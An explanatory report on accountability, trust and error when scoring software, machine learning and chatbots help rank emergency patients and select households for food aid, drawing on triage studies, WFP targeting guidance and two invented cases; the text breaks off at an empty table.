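# Public trust and accountability when AI allocates emergency care and food aid

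## What triage and aid targeting are, and what accountability means

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit when not everyone can be treated at once. Aid targeting means choosing which communities, households or individuals qualify for help such as food rations or cash. Hospitals, ambulance services, governments and aid agencies have long made these decisions using judgement and simple written rules. Some now add scoring formulas and machine learning, which makes it harder to say who owes an explanation when a patient waits too long or a family loses its food aid. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

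People still do much of this work. Triage is mainly a nurse's task, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *Emergency Department Triage* (2025), a joint statement with the Emergency Nurses Association. In food aid, the United Nations World Food Programme's strategic evaluation of its own targeting (WFP, 2026) found that when the agency selects households by vulnerability, it mostly relies on communities to identify them, although data-driven and mixed methods are spreading.

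### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are fictional.

In the hospital case, a 58-year-old woman walks into an emergency department at night with pain between her shoulder blades. A nurse enters her pulse, her blood pressure and a line of notes. Software recommends level 3 on a five-level scale. The waiting room is full, the nurse accepts the recommendation, and the woman waits two hours. She turns out to have a tear in the wall of her aorta, the main artery from the heart.

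In the ration case, a family of seven in a refugee camp has received food every month for three years. The aid agency has money for about half of the households it considers short of food, so it scores them all with a formula and feeds those below a cut-off. After a new survey, the family's score rises past the cut-off because a clerk has recorded the eldest son, who left the camp in spring, as a working adult in the household. The family drops off the next list and gets a text message saying it no longer qualifies.

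Who decided? Each case has at least seven candidates.

| Candidate | Hospital case | Ration case |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Trained the model on past visits and chose what it would predict | Built the database that recalculates scores and updates the list |
| Buyer | The hospital group that picked the product | The headquarters that picked the system |
| Rule-setter | The committee that matched the software's output to the five levels | The analysts who chose the formula and the cut-off |
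| Data clerk | The desk that failed to link the woman's earlier records | The clerk who recorded the absent son |
| Front-line worker | The nurse who accepted level 3 | The partner charity's staff who handed out food from the list |
| Manager | The head of department who set the night's staffing | The country director who approved the list |
| Funder | The ministry or insurer that set the budget | The government that cut its donation |

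In the triage case, only the nurse met the patient, and in the ration case, nobody considered the family individually on the day it lost its food. Each party that might be held responsible can plausibly blame another. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes this pattern for disaster technologies generally.

### Triage and its errors

The American College of Emergency Physicians defines triage as a rapid evaluation of how urgent and severe a patient's condition is (its acuity), which determines the order or place in which staff see the patient. It recommends a validated scale such as the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level I for the most critically ill to level V for the least. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the ESI.

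Under-triage means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition warrants, and over-triage means giving a higher one. Under-triage harms the patient, while over-triage harms whoever waits behind the over-triaged patient, and that harm is much harder to trace.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 adults with a brain haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack whom nurses had triaged with the ESI at 21 Californian hospitals. They estimated that 36.7% were under-triaged. Among patients with a torn aorta, those under-triaged waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order and 64 minutes longer to leave for definitive care. Among heart attack patients, the differences in time to the key tests were under a minute, probably because nurses in all these departments follow a protocol for a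 rapid electrocardiogram. The harm from a wrong triage level therefore depends on what else the department does for the patient.

The measure also relies on hindsight. Sax and colleagues labelled a patient under-triaged partly from the treatment the patient later needed, so a nurse's decision can count as under-triage even if it was sensible given what was visible on arrival. Reported rates also depend on the definition used. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition that counted only cases with potential for harm.

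### Targeting, prioritization and their errors

WFP's *Targeting and Prioritization* distinguishes targeting, which selects who qualifies for aid, from prioritization, which selects who among them receives it when there is not enough for all. Agencies also use "prioritization" to describe reducing rations. WFP's *Considerations for prioritising humanitarian assistance* (2025) contrasts a "breadth" approach, which gives everyone less food, with a "depth" approach, which gives fewer people adequate rations. The distinction between targeting and prioritization matters to the family in the ration case because the agency can agree that they need food and still leave them off the list.

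Exclusion error means leaving out someone who should receive help, and inclusion error means including someone who should not. *Robustness and Sensitivity analysis*, from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), equates them with false negatives and false positives in statistics. WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) gives an example in which 70 of 100 people are vulnerable and the criteria select 50. Ten of the 50 selected are not vulnerable, so the inclusion error is 20%. Thirty of the 70 vulnerable people are left out, so the exclusion error is 43%.

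Part of that 43% comes from the shortage of places. With 50 places for 70 vulnerable people, even perfect criteria would leave out 20, an exclusion error of 29%. A lottery for the same places would on average exclude 50% of the vulnerable, with an inclusion error of 30%. WFP tells its offices never to tolerate an error rate of 50% or more, since selection would then be no better than random. In this example, an inclusion error of 30% is already no better than random, so an error rate means little without the number of people in need and the number of places.

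The same note distinguishes design errors, where the criteria miss people in need even when staff apply them perfectly, from implementation errors, where sound criteria are applied badly. The mistake about the absent son is an implementation error, and checking one record would correct it. If the formula had given too little weight to illness in the family, the family would still go hungry even with every record correct.

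### Rules, scores, models and who has the last word

The software behind such a list may be very simple. A fixed rule is a condition that people write down, for example that every household with a child under two qualifies, and anyone can check it by hand. A statistical score adds up weighted traits:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here each x is a trait, such as the number of children or the type of roof, and each b is its weight, which analysts usually estimate from survey data. A proxy means test is a score of this kind that estimates a household's poverty from observable traits. WFP, UNHCR and the World Bank developed one together in Jordan.

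A machine-learning model also derives its predictions from past cases, but it can combine hundreds of traits in ways that nobody wrote down or can easily work through on paper. A language model is a machine-learning model trained on text. It can process a nurse's free-text notes and produce a written answer, which may vary with the wording of the notes. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study of triage nurses in China, describes a triage system built on ChatGPT whose developers tested its consistency as well as its accuracy. A plain formula doesn't need a consistency test because the same inputs always give the same score.

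The legal definition of AI covers only part of this range. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. It excludes systems that run only on rules written by people, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, a law firm's summary, adds that some uses of linear and logistic regression are also excluded. A formula that removes thousands of families from a ration list may therefore not count as AI under the Act.

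Whether software or a person makes the final decision does not depend on how complex the software is. With decision support, software recommends and a person formally decides, as in the hospital case. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case, as in the ration case, even though the formula there is short. Emergency medicine strongly favours decision support. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found that 10 of 18 studies stressed that AI should support clinicians, who stay accountable for the patient. However, the nurses in the Chinese study had only a vague understanding of their own responsibilities once AI took part in triage. Formal approval by a person is meaningful human oversight only if that person has the time, information, skill and authority to change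 the result.

### Accountability as a relationship

The most useful account of accountability for these cases comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between two parties, which he calls an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what it did and defend it, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal, or an interest group. People often use the word more loosely, to praise good government.

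Consequences are the disputed element of accountability, because some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who can only publish findings still counts as a forum if parliament may act on those findings.

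Transparency and consultation are good, but neither amounts to accountability under this definition. Publishing a formula does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. Accountability comes after a decision, so consulting people beforehand does not provide it.

The definition first requires an actor, and in the ration case there would be one on paper if the agency followed WFP's rules. WFP's *Targeting and prioritization* (2021) has analysts and programme staff design the strategy together and programme staff oversee its application. Under the 2025 guidance on prioritising aid, a working group documents the decision and the country director approves it. The director answers to headquarters and to donors, who can ask questions and withhold money. That forum works, as shown in 2023, when WFP began tightening its controls on targeting after donors demanded more assurance.

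The family is in a much weaker position. The text message gives them information but no justification. UNHCR and WFP say in a brief on appeals that households who disagree with their category should have the option of a review, and a reviewer who could restore the ration would complete the accountability relationship. But the evaluators of WFP's targeting found that complaint channels rarely work as appeals, because offices keep little or no reserve for people whose complaints are valid. The agency could be fully accountable to its donors for the list but hardly accountable to the family.

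Even a willing forum may struggle to identify the right actor to hold accountable. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways to handle it. A forum can hold the organisation liable, call the person at the top to account, hold any member answerable for everyone, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the most morally adequate, but it also takes the most work, as the seven rows of the table suggest.

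### Causation, blame and liability

Accountability is easy to confuse with causation, moral responsibility and legal liability. Causation concerns what made a difference to the outcome. The clerk's entry caused the family's removal, and so did the donor's cut, because the cut-off would have been higher with more money. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise, which usually requires that a person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. A tired clerk who copied an old form may have caused the harm but deserve little blame. Legal liability concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay, and it may fall on an employer who did nothing wrong personally.

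The country director may have to explain the list even if the director caused no harm, deserves no blame and faces no lawsuit. So someone can still be accountable when there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although no person meets the usual conditions for it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust, trustworthiness and perceived legitimacy can each exist without the others. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, and trustworthiness is whether that person or thing deserves to be relied on. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and did so properly, even if they dislike the result.

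People's trust in a tool can exceed its performance. WFP's own staff reported high trust in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a five-phase scale of hunger by area. Yet the evaluators found that choosing areas by phase can exclude many people in need, because one grade for a whole district hides the differences within it. The scale may work well for comparing districts but poorly for finding hungry households in a district with a mild grade, so trust in it should depend on the task. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

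People also sometimes distrust systems that deserve trust. The evaluators judged the targeting methods in the countries they studied largely appropriate, and attributed criticism more to ignorance of how WFP worked than to opposition to its methods. This evidence is weaker because WFP does not systematically measure exclusion and inclusion errors, so some of the critics may have been right. One form of undue distrust is algorithm aversion, a preference for a human or traditional procedure over an algorithm that performs as well or better.

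WFP notes that communities may see an equal cut to everyone's ration as the fairer option, even though the most vulnerable may be unable to cope on the smaller amount.

### What is different in a crisis

When help is scarce, even a correct decision leaves someone without it. WFP's funding gap was 66% in October 2025, so restoring one family's ration can mean removing another's. Staff also have little time to reconsider. The Chinese triage nurses have three to five minutes to gather a patient's information and assign a level. Data are poor because insecurity and displacement keep surveyors away and make records out of date. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies, concludes that AI is not yet well suited to new situations, to those without suitable training data, or to moral trade-offs, and a crisis often involves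 all three. Finally, the people affected cannot go elsewhere. The European Humanitarian Forum's *Collaboration for expanded refugee outcomes* points out that refugees in many countries have few ways to earn a living and depend largely on aid. A long queue at a food distribution point therefore does not show that the people in it trust the list.

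## How software ranks emergency patients

A triage nurse working without software assigns each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) by answering a short series of questions. A patient who needs life-saving treatment immediately is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation or severe distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, the patient will use. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5, although very abnormal vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

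TriageGO, a program that Johns Hopkins University developed and the device maker Radiometer sells, predicts what will happen to a patient and recommends one of the same five levels that nurses use. A nurse assigns level 3 based on the expected workload, whereas TriageGO's level 3 mostly reflects the patient's chance of being admitted to hospital.

### From arrival data to a level

Suppose the emergency department in the invented hospital case uses TriageGO. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) lists the system's inputs as age, sex, how the patient arrived, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, the main complaint and current medical problems. The 58-year-old woman walked in, her vital signs are close to normal and her complaint is back pain. The field for medical problems is empty because the desk failed to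 link her earlier records. The nurse's free-text notes are not an input, so a remark that the pain began suddenly would not affect the recommendation.

The program uses these data to estimate each patient's probability of critical care, emergency surgery and admission to hospital. Critical care means death in hospital or admission to intensive care, and surgery counts only if it happens within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge the patient. The developers train separate models for each site.

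*What if AI ran ER triage?*, a news article, identifies the technique as a random forest, which is much older than language models. (The article adds that random forests rely on neural networks, which is wrong.) A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no splits, such as whether systolic pressure is below 100 or whether the patient is over 65, and each path ends in a group of past patients who gave the same answers. If 4 of the 100 past patients in that group needed critical care, the tree's estimate is 4%. A single tree tends to fit accidents in the old data, so the training procedure grows hundreds of them, each from a random sample of past visits and with only a random selection of traits available at each split. The forest's estimate is the average over all T trees:

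p(x) = [p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p_T(x)] / T

Thresholds then turn the probabilities into a level. Patients with a high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery go to level 1 or 2, and for everyone else the probability of admission determines whether the level is 3, 4 or 5. In an invented example, if the threshold for level 2 is a 4% risk of critical care and the forest gives the woman 3%, her 40% chance of admission puts her at level 3. With a threshold of 2.5%, the same data would have put her at level 2, along with every other patient whose risk was between 2.5% and 4%, and all of them would compete for the same beds. The training data cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how many false alarms a department will accept to catch one more critically ill patient.

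The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation in words. The program generates the explanation from Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs:

prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each φ is how much one input, such as a normal oxygen level, raised or lowered this patient's risk relative to the average. The nurse can see which recorded inputs drove the recommendation, but not what the record left out. For example, a difference in blood pressure between the two arms is a classic sign of a torn aorta, but an explanation based on a single pressure reading cannot show that difference. The nurse can still choose another level.

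### Before and after in three departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025, NEJM AI) provides the main evidence on TriageGO in use. Taylor and colleagues compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one US health system during the 180 days before and after each introduced the software. Among patients who turned out to need critical care, the share whom nurses had given high priority rose from 78.8% to 83.1%. The share of all visits assigned to the low-acuity levels (4 and 5) rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share assigned to level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%.

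Percentages of such different groups are hard to compare, so it helps to apply them to 200 arrivals of whom 10 need critical care.

| Out of 200 arrivals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–2 | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| Level 3 | 97.6 | 79.4 |
| Levels 4–5 | 47.8 | 70.8 |
| Need critical care and have high priority | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Need critical care but have lower priority | 2.1 | 1.7 |

For every 200 arrivals, 0.4 more critically ill patients got high priority, or about one more in every 465 arrivals. The larger change was in levels 4 and 5, which gained 23 people. These levels often lead to a fast-track area where staff treat minor problems quickly. The high-priority group also shrank slightly while including slightly more of the patients who needed it, so the sorting improved. But almost 2 of the 10 critically ill patients still waited with a lower priority, and it matters a great deal whether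 they were at level 3 or among the 71 people judged to have minor problems.

A before-and-after design cannot show how much of this the software caused. Other changes around the start date, such as in staffing, training or the mix of patients, could have contributed. The rollout ran from May 2021 to April 2023, when waves of COVID-19 kept changing who came to hospital. The three departments started at different times, so a single coincidence is a less likely explanation. After adjusting for known differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of a 19-minute fall in the median length of stay to the software. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. The measure of success also depends partly on clinical decisions, since doctors decide who goes to intensive care and may know the triage level when they do.

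Several evaluators of TriageGO have a financial interest in it. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson are entitled to royalties and work for Danaher Diagnostics, part of the corporation that owns Radiometer. Hinson is also one of Taylor's co-authors, and Taylor reports research funding from another Danaher company. These ties are a good reason to want a randomized trial run by people with no stake in the product, though they do not make the figures wrong.

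Hospitals also have a financial interest in the software. In an analysis funded by Danaher, Levin and colleagues report that revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million as visits rose by 9.6%. The researchers estimate that operating margin rose by $12.6 million or $0.9 million, depending on how they modelled costs. A hospital could be satisfied with the software because patients move through faster, even if it did nothing for the critically ill.

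### Accurate predictions and unchanged decisions

The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* reports that most studies of AI triage measure how well a model predicts, and few measure what happens to patients. The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht, the Netherlands, measured both. It tested RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of death within 31 days. The trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, describes the trial as the first randomized study of the clinical impact of such a model in an emergency department.

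Researchers randomly assigned 1,303 adults to ordinary care or to ordinary care in which the doctor also saw the score. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a news report on the results, gives the score an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups, in this case patients who died and patients who survived. An AUROC of 0.84 means that if one patient is picked at random from each group, the one who died has the higher score 84% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The doctors' answers about how worried they were, how severe the illness was and whether a death would surprise them had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76.

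The score predicted death better than the doctors did, but it changed the treatment plan of 1 patient in 644. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups, and 45 patients died in each. The score was higher than doctors expected in 26.6% of cases and lower in 24.6%, so it did not simply repeat what they already knew.

The timing probably explains part of this, because doctors saw the score only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. Doctors also can't decide what to do from a risk of death alone, since a frail patient may be very likely to die whatever the hospital tries. TriageGO recommends a specific action before the nurse has chosen one, so MARS-ED does not refute Taylor's findings. But the MARS-ED result does mean that a good AUROC, often the only evidence for a triage product, is not evidence that patients receive different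 care.

### The Infermedica comparison

Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, reports a much more dramatic result from a state hospital in Istanbul. The study compared three ways of triaging adults, with 6,000 patients in each group. One was Infermedica, commercial software that takes a patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, asks follow-up questions and recommends an urgency category. The others were the ESI and the Manchester Triage System, a five-colour scale common in Europe. Patients triaged with Infermedica had 61% lower odds of dying in the department than those triaged with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39).

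It is unclear how patients ended up in each group. The abstract describes the study as randomized, while the discussion calls it observational. Boğa identified eligible patients through the hospital's electronic records, had a computer select 18,000 of them and then divided these among the three systems while balancing age and sex. The study excluded people who visited more than once during the study period and people whom the hospital later transferred. A nurse has to know which system to use when a patient arrives, but nobody can know then whether the patient will return or be transferred. The ethics committee approved the study seven months after data collection ended, as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. But standard care at the hospital was a three-colour scale, and its nurses had just received 24 hours of training in three other systems.

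The two groups also appear to differ. Boğa rated all patients as good, moderate or poor risk by a common standard, using their vital signs on arrival, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses. Of the Manchester patients, 20.0% were rated poor risk, compared with 9.9% of the Infermedica patients. With 6,000 people in each group, random assignment would practically never produce such a gap. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which could explain extra deaths even if the software made no difference, or the risk rating itself depended on the triage system.

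The implied number of deaths also seems too high. The confidence interval around the odds ratio (0.32 to 0.47) is narrow enough to imply roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 380 in the Manchester group, or about 2.5% and 6.3%. These patients would have died during a single emergency visit, even though Boğa had excluded anyone with unstable vital signs. By comparison, 6.9% of patients died over a whole month in MARS-ED, where the median age was 69 and doctors admitted most patients to hospital.

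*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial of 15,965 patients in which software warned doctors about high-risk heart tracings. The 90-day death rate was 3.6% with the warnings and 4.3% without. That is a substantial benefit for software, but far smaller than the one in Istanbul.

Other figures in the paper are similarly doubtful. Reviewers looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, but the results table reports 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000, as if they had read every chart. Satisfaction scores ranged only from 8 to 10 for Infermedica and from 6 to 8 for Manchester. Boğa cautions against causal conclusions and declares no financial ties to the companies. The software is not a credible explanation for the odds ratio of 0.39.

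### Language models and consumer chatbots

People can now ask a chatbot how urgent their symptoms are before any nurse sees them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for such questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 short written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. The program had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now.

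In the study's main test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This was 33 of 64 responses, all about asthma attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of the program's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The program handled textbook emergencies well but did badly when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed no doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

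When a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise. The physicians on the team considered nearly all of the shifted recommendations acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule out a clinically important difference.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then ran the same 60 cases through GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original wording, the models under-triaged the patient in 8 of 48 responses to the emergency cases (17%). All eight errors concerned the asthma attack described by symptoms alone. When the models received the same facts in a patient's own style and answered in ordinary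 prose, the rate was 50%, but in every response counted as an error, the advice was to see a doctor the same day. This counted as under-triage because the scale has no category between "now" and "24 to 48 hours".

The answer format can drastically change what a model recommends. In a separate test with one asthma case, GPT-5.2 picked the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while both Claude models were right every time in either format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so the original 52% result stands for that product at that time, but it is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. Worsening asthma is the better-supported concern because chatbots had trouble with it in both studies.

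Products for professionals may fail in the other direction. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a platform for physicians leaned towards caution.

Other researchers have given language models the triage nurse's task. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models read a triage conversation and assigned an ESI level, in some runs after working through the relevant steps in order. The failure described in the title could easily harm the woman in the hospital case, who mentions back pain first and the important details later.

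*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) used records from a Boston hospital and asked models to compare patients two at a time. This resembles the real problem of deciding whom to see next, but the answers can be circular, with A before B, B before C and C before A, so that no queue fits them all. The test treated the level assigned by the triage nurse as the right answer. Sax and colleagues found that nurses often under-triage dangerous conditions, so a model could score well by repeating the nurses' mistakes. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) avoided this problem by judging both the nurses and the models, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, against paediatric specialists.

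The best-known result of 2026 concerned diagnosis. That spring, news outlets reported that AI had beaten doctors in a real emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quoted Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, saying that the model coped with messy real-world data. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) first presented the study, by a team from Harvard, Stanford and other institutions, as a preprint, and *Science* published it on 30 April 2026. The researchers gave written records of patients at a Boston hospital to OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and to two experienced physicians, and asked for likely diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

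At triage, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians, according to epocrates' summary of the published version. In the preprint, the model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information is available. The published results appeared in Science more than a year after OpenAI released o1 in December 2024.

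A diagnosis doesn't establish how urgently a patient needs care, however. A nurse can see that a patient can't wait without knowing whether the cause is a torn aorta or a heart attack, and a correct diagnosis of asthma doesn't show how urgent the attack is. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often centre on triage and immediate treatment more than on diagnostic accuracy. Their study shows that a language model can extract more from a sparse record than experienced doctors can, which is a strong reason to test one in a triage trial.

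### Emergency calls and ventilators

Ambulance dispatchers have to rank patients without seeing them. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. The trial covered situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. Software scored each patient from the call notes and the answers to structured questions, and in half of the situations it showed the dispatcher which patient had the highest score. The dispatcher then chose a patient after consulting the nurses who had taken the calls.

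The ambulance went first to the patient who proved sickest on the crew's first measurements in 68.3% of situations with the software, compared with 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers say that a different random seed in their handling of missing data could move it to either side of the threshold. An earlier randomized trial by Blomberg and colleagues found no effect from software that alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The Swedish trial therefore provides modest evidence of a small benefit, but its design is much stronger than that of the TriageGO study.

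When hospitals feared in 2020 that COVID-19 would leave them with too few ventilators, many US states and hospital groups planned to rank patients using scoring rules that involved no machine learning. The rules relied partly on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for the state of each of six organ systems. Anyone can add up the total by hand. A high total lowered a patient's priority, because planners took it as a sign that the patient would probably die even with a ventilator. In an emergency department, a high risk of death moves a patient to the front of the queue. The same kind of prediction can justify opposite decisions, depending on an ethical choice about whom to save. In MARS-ED, SOFA was one of three standard scores with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.75, so it was not an especially good predictor.

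### What a hospital can reconstruct about one patient

Suppose the woman survives and asks why she waited two hours. If the hospital has kept the right records, it can look up the data the nurse entered and when, the model version and thresholds in force that night, the recommendation, the explanation on the screen and the level the nurse chose. The Swedish trial shows that keeping such records is practical. Its system calculated and stored a score for every patient, even when the dispatcher never saw it, and the researchers recorded the dates they retrained the model.

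If investigators have a saved copy of a random forest, they can rerun the case as well as read the log. The same inputs always produce the same output, so they can add the medical problems that the desk failed to link and see whether the recommendation changes from level 3 to level 2. If it does, the missing record affected the advice. Investigators can't run this test if the hospital has retrained the model and discarded the old one, or if someone has corrected the patient's record without preserving what it contained that night.

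A language model is harder to examine in this way. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 identical attempts. Rerunning the model could show how often it gave each answer, but not which answer a particular patient had received. To establish that, the hospital would need to have saved the original answer and the exact text that produced it. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version of the model, which could make a rerun impossible.

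No log records why the nurse accepted level 3. The entry is the same whether the nurse weighed the evidence and agreed or clicked without reading. The hospital also can't establish what the nurse would have done without the software. The Swedish researchers could measure the software's effect for a group. Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest score 54.0% of the time when they couldn't see the scores and 80.9% of the time when they could. The display therefore changed roughly 27 decisions in every 100, though the researchers couldn't identify which ones.

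## How food aid lists are drawn up

A triage nurse ranks patients who have already reached the hospital, but an aid agency starts with no list of the people who need help, in a country where millions may be hungry. Before a formula scores the family in the invented ration case, other people decide which districts will get food and how many places there are on the list.

### From a hungry country to a distribution point

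An aid agency starts with a needs assessment, which uses surveys and other data to estimate how many people are short of food and where they live. It then chooses which areas to help. WFP (2026), in the strategic evaluation of its targeting, reports that it commonly picks areas in phase 3 (crisis) or worse on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification. When money is even tighter, it concentrates on phases 4 and 5.

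Within each area, targeting and then prioritization narrow the population to a list of households. Staff or partner charities register people, and verification then checks whether everyone on the list exists, meets the criteria and appears only once. Distribution follows. The order of these steps varies. In Kenya, registration came before targeting because the agencies needed the register to sort households.

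Early choices are hard to undo because once an office decides how many people to feed, it sets budgets, buys food and signs contracts with partners. This leaves little for people whose appeals succeed. Most offices' procedures also require eligibility checks, but the evaluators found little evidence that staff carry them out consistently.

In the countries WFP supports, the number of people facing acute food insecurity rose from 135 million in 2019 to over 319 million in 2025, but funding for humanitarian operations across all agencies halved in 2025. WFP planned to feed 110 million people in 2026, according to Sustainability ME News' *WFP to Focus on Feeding 110 Million Most Vulnerable in 2026*. That is about a third of the 319 million.

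### Ways of choosing households

A blanket approach gives aid to everyone in an area, while a status-based approach gives it to everyone with a certain status, such as registered refugees. Both are fast and leave out few people in the group they cover, but they also give food to households that could manage without it.

In community-based targeting, local people identify the neediest households, often through a committee or public meeting. People tend to accept the results more readily. However, the evaluators found that some consultations had no safeguards against elite capture, in which influential residents steer aid towards themselves and their allies. They also found that women sometimes had little real say.

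Data-driven targeting ranks households using a census, a survey or a register. It lets an agency redraw the list when its budget changes, but it requires recent data and access to the area. Hybrid methods combine data-driven targeting with community selection. In Haiti, for example, WFP takes names from a government social registry and asks communities to validate them.

WFP still relies mostly on communities to choose who receives food. Its offices often use data where a census exists and surveys are possible, and turn to communities where data or access is poor. This is sensible, but offices rarely document why they chose a method, so a family that loses its food aid may be unable to find out why the office used a formula instead of a committee.

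### How a proxy means test works

At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests in social programmes, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). The tests are popular where governments lack reliable records of income.

Analysts first interview a sample of households in detail about what they consume. In Togo's national survey, which covered more than 200 food and non-food items, an interview took about three hours. Interviewing every household this way would take too long, so the analysts use the sample's answers to set the weights in a score that predicts consumption from traits an interviewer can record in minutes. A household qualifies if its predicted consumption is below the cut-off.

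Suppose the formula in the ration case predicts monthly spending per person in dollars. It starts at 24, subtracts 1.5 for each child, adds 5 for each working adult and adds 4 for an iron roof. The family has four children, one working adult and an iron roof, so its score is 24 − 6 + 5 + 4 = 27. It qualifies because its score is below the cut-off of 30. When the clerk wrongly records the absent son as a second working adult, the error adds 5 to the score, more than three children subtract, and the family drops off the list with a score of 32.

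The cut-off can also change. When money is short, analysts sort households by score and work upwards from the poorest until the places run out. If a donor reduced its funding and the cut-off fell from 30 to 26, the family would lose its food aid even if every record were correct.

### How often the methods find the poorest

In another invented example, a district has 10,000 households, of which 3,000 are most in need, and the agency has 3,000 places. If 60% of the places go to those households, 1,800 of the neediest get food, 1,200 don't, and 1,200 less needy households get food instead. A lottery would reach about 900 of the neediest, half as many. The 1,200 households left out still have a valid complaint, but without more food the agency could include them all only by finding and removing the 1,200 less needy households.

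A figure of 60% is realistic for a good proxy means test. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods in southern Bangladesh, using detailed consumption data from 5,006 households as the benchmark, and reanalysed data from Togo. The table gives the share of the poorest households that each method selected.

| Method | Bangladesh, poorest 21% | Togo, poorest 29% |
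|---|---|---|
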